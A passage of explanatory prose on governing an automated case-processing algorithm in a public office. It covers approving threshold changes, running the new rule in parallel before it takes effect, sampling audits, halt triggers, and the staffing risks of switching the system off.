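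Changing the threshold needs the same control as changing the model. The named owner should approve the change in writing and state its expected effect on coverage and on errors for each group. Before it takes effect, the office can run the new rule alongside the old one without acting on its results, and have people review the cases the two rules would handle differently. If the new rule would automate another 2,000 cases a month, the office should sample from those, because an audit of all covered cases would mostly contain cases whose treatment hasn't changed. The EDPS adds that institutions should reconsider their human oversight whenever they update a system, since a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

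The checklist also includes reviewing root causes after a failure and letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Agreeing in advance on what triggers a halt, such as two serious errors in one month's audit sample, helps. Otherwise, someone will have to weigh an uncertain risk against the backlog that a halt would be sure to cause.

Halting the algorithm, or just making the threshold stricter, can be riskier than leaving it unchanged. In the 1,000-case example, each easy case returned to people makes an error more likely, even if the extra work doesn't tire anyone, and switching the algorithm off more than triples the staff's workload. An office that has cut its staff to match the smaller workload would not have enough people to handle the cases without the algorithm.
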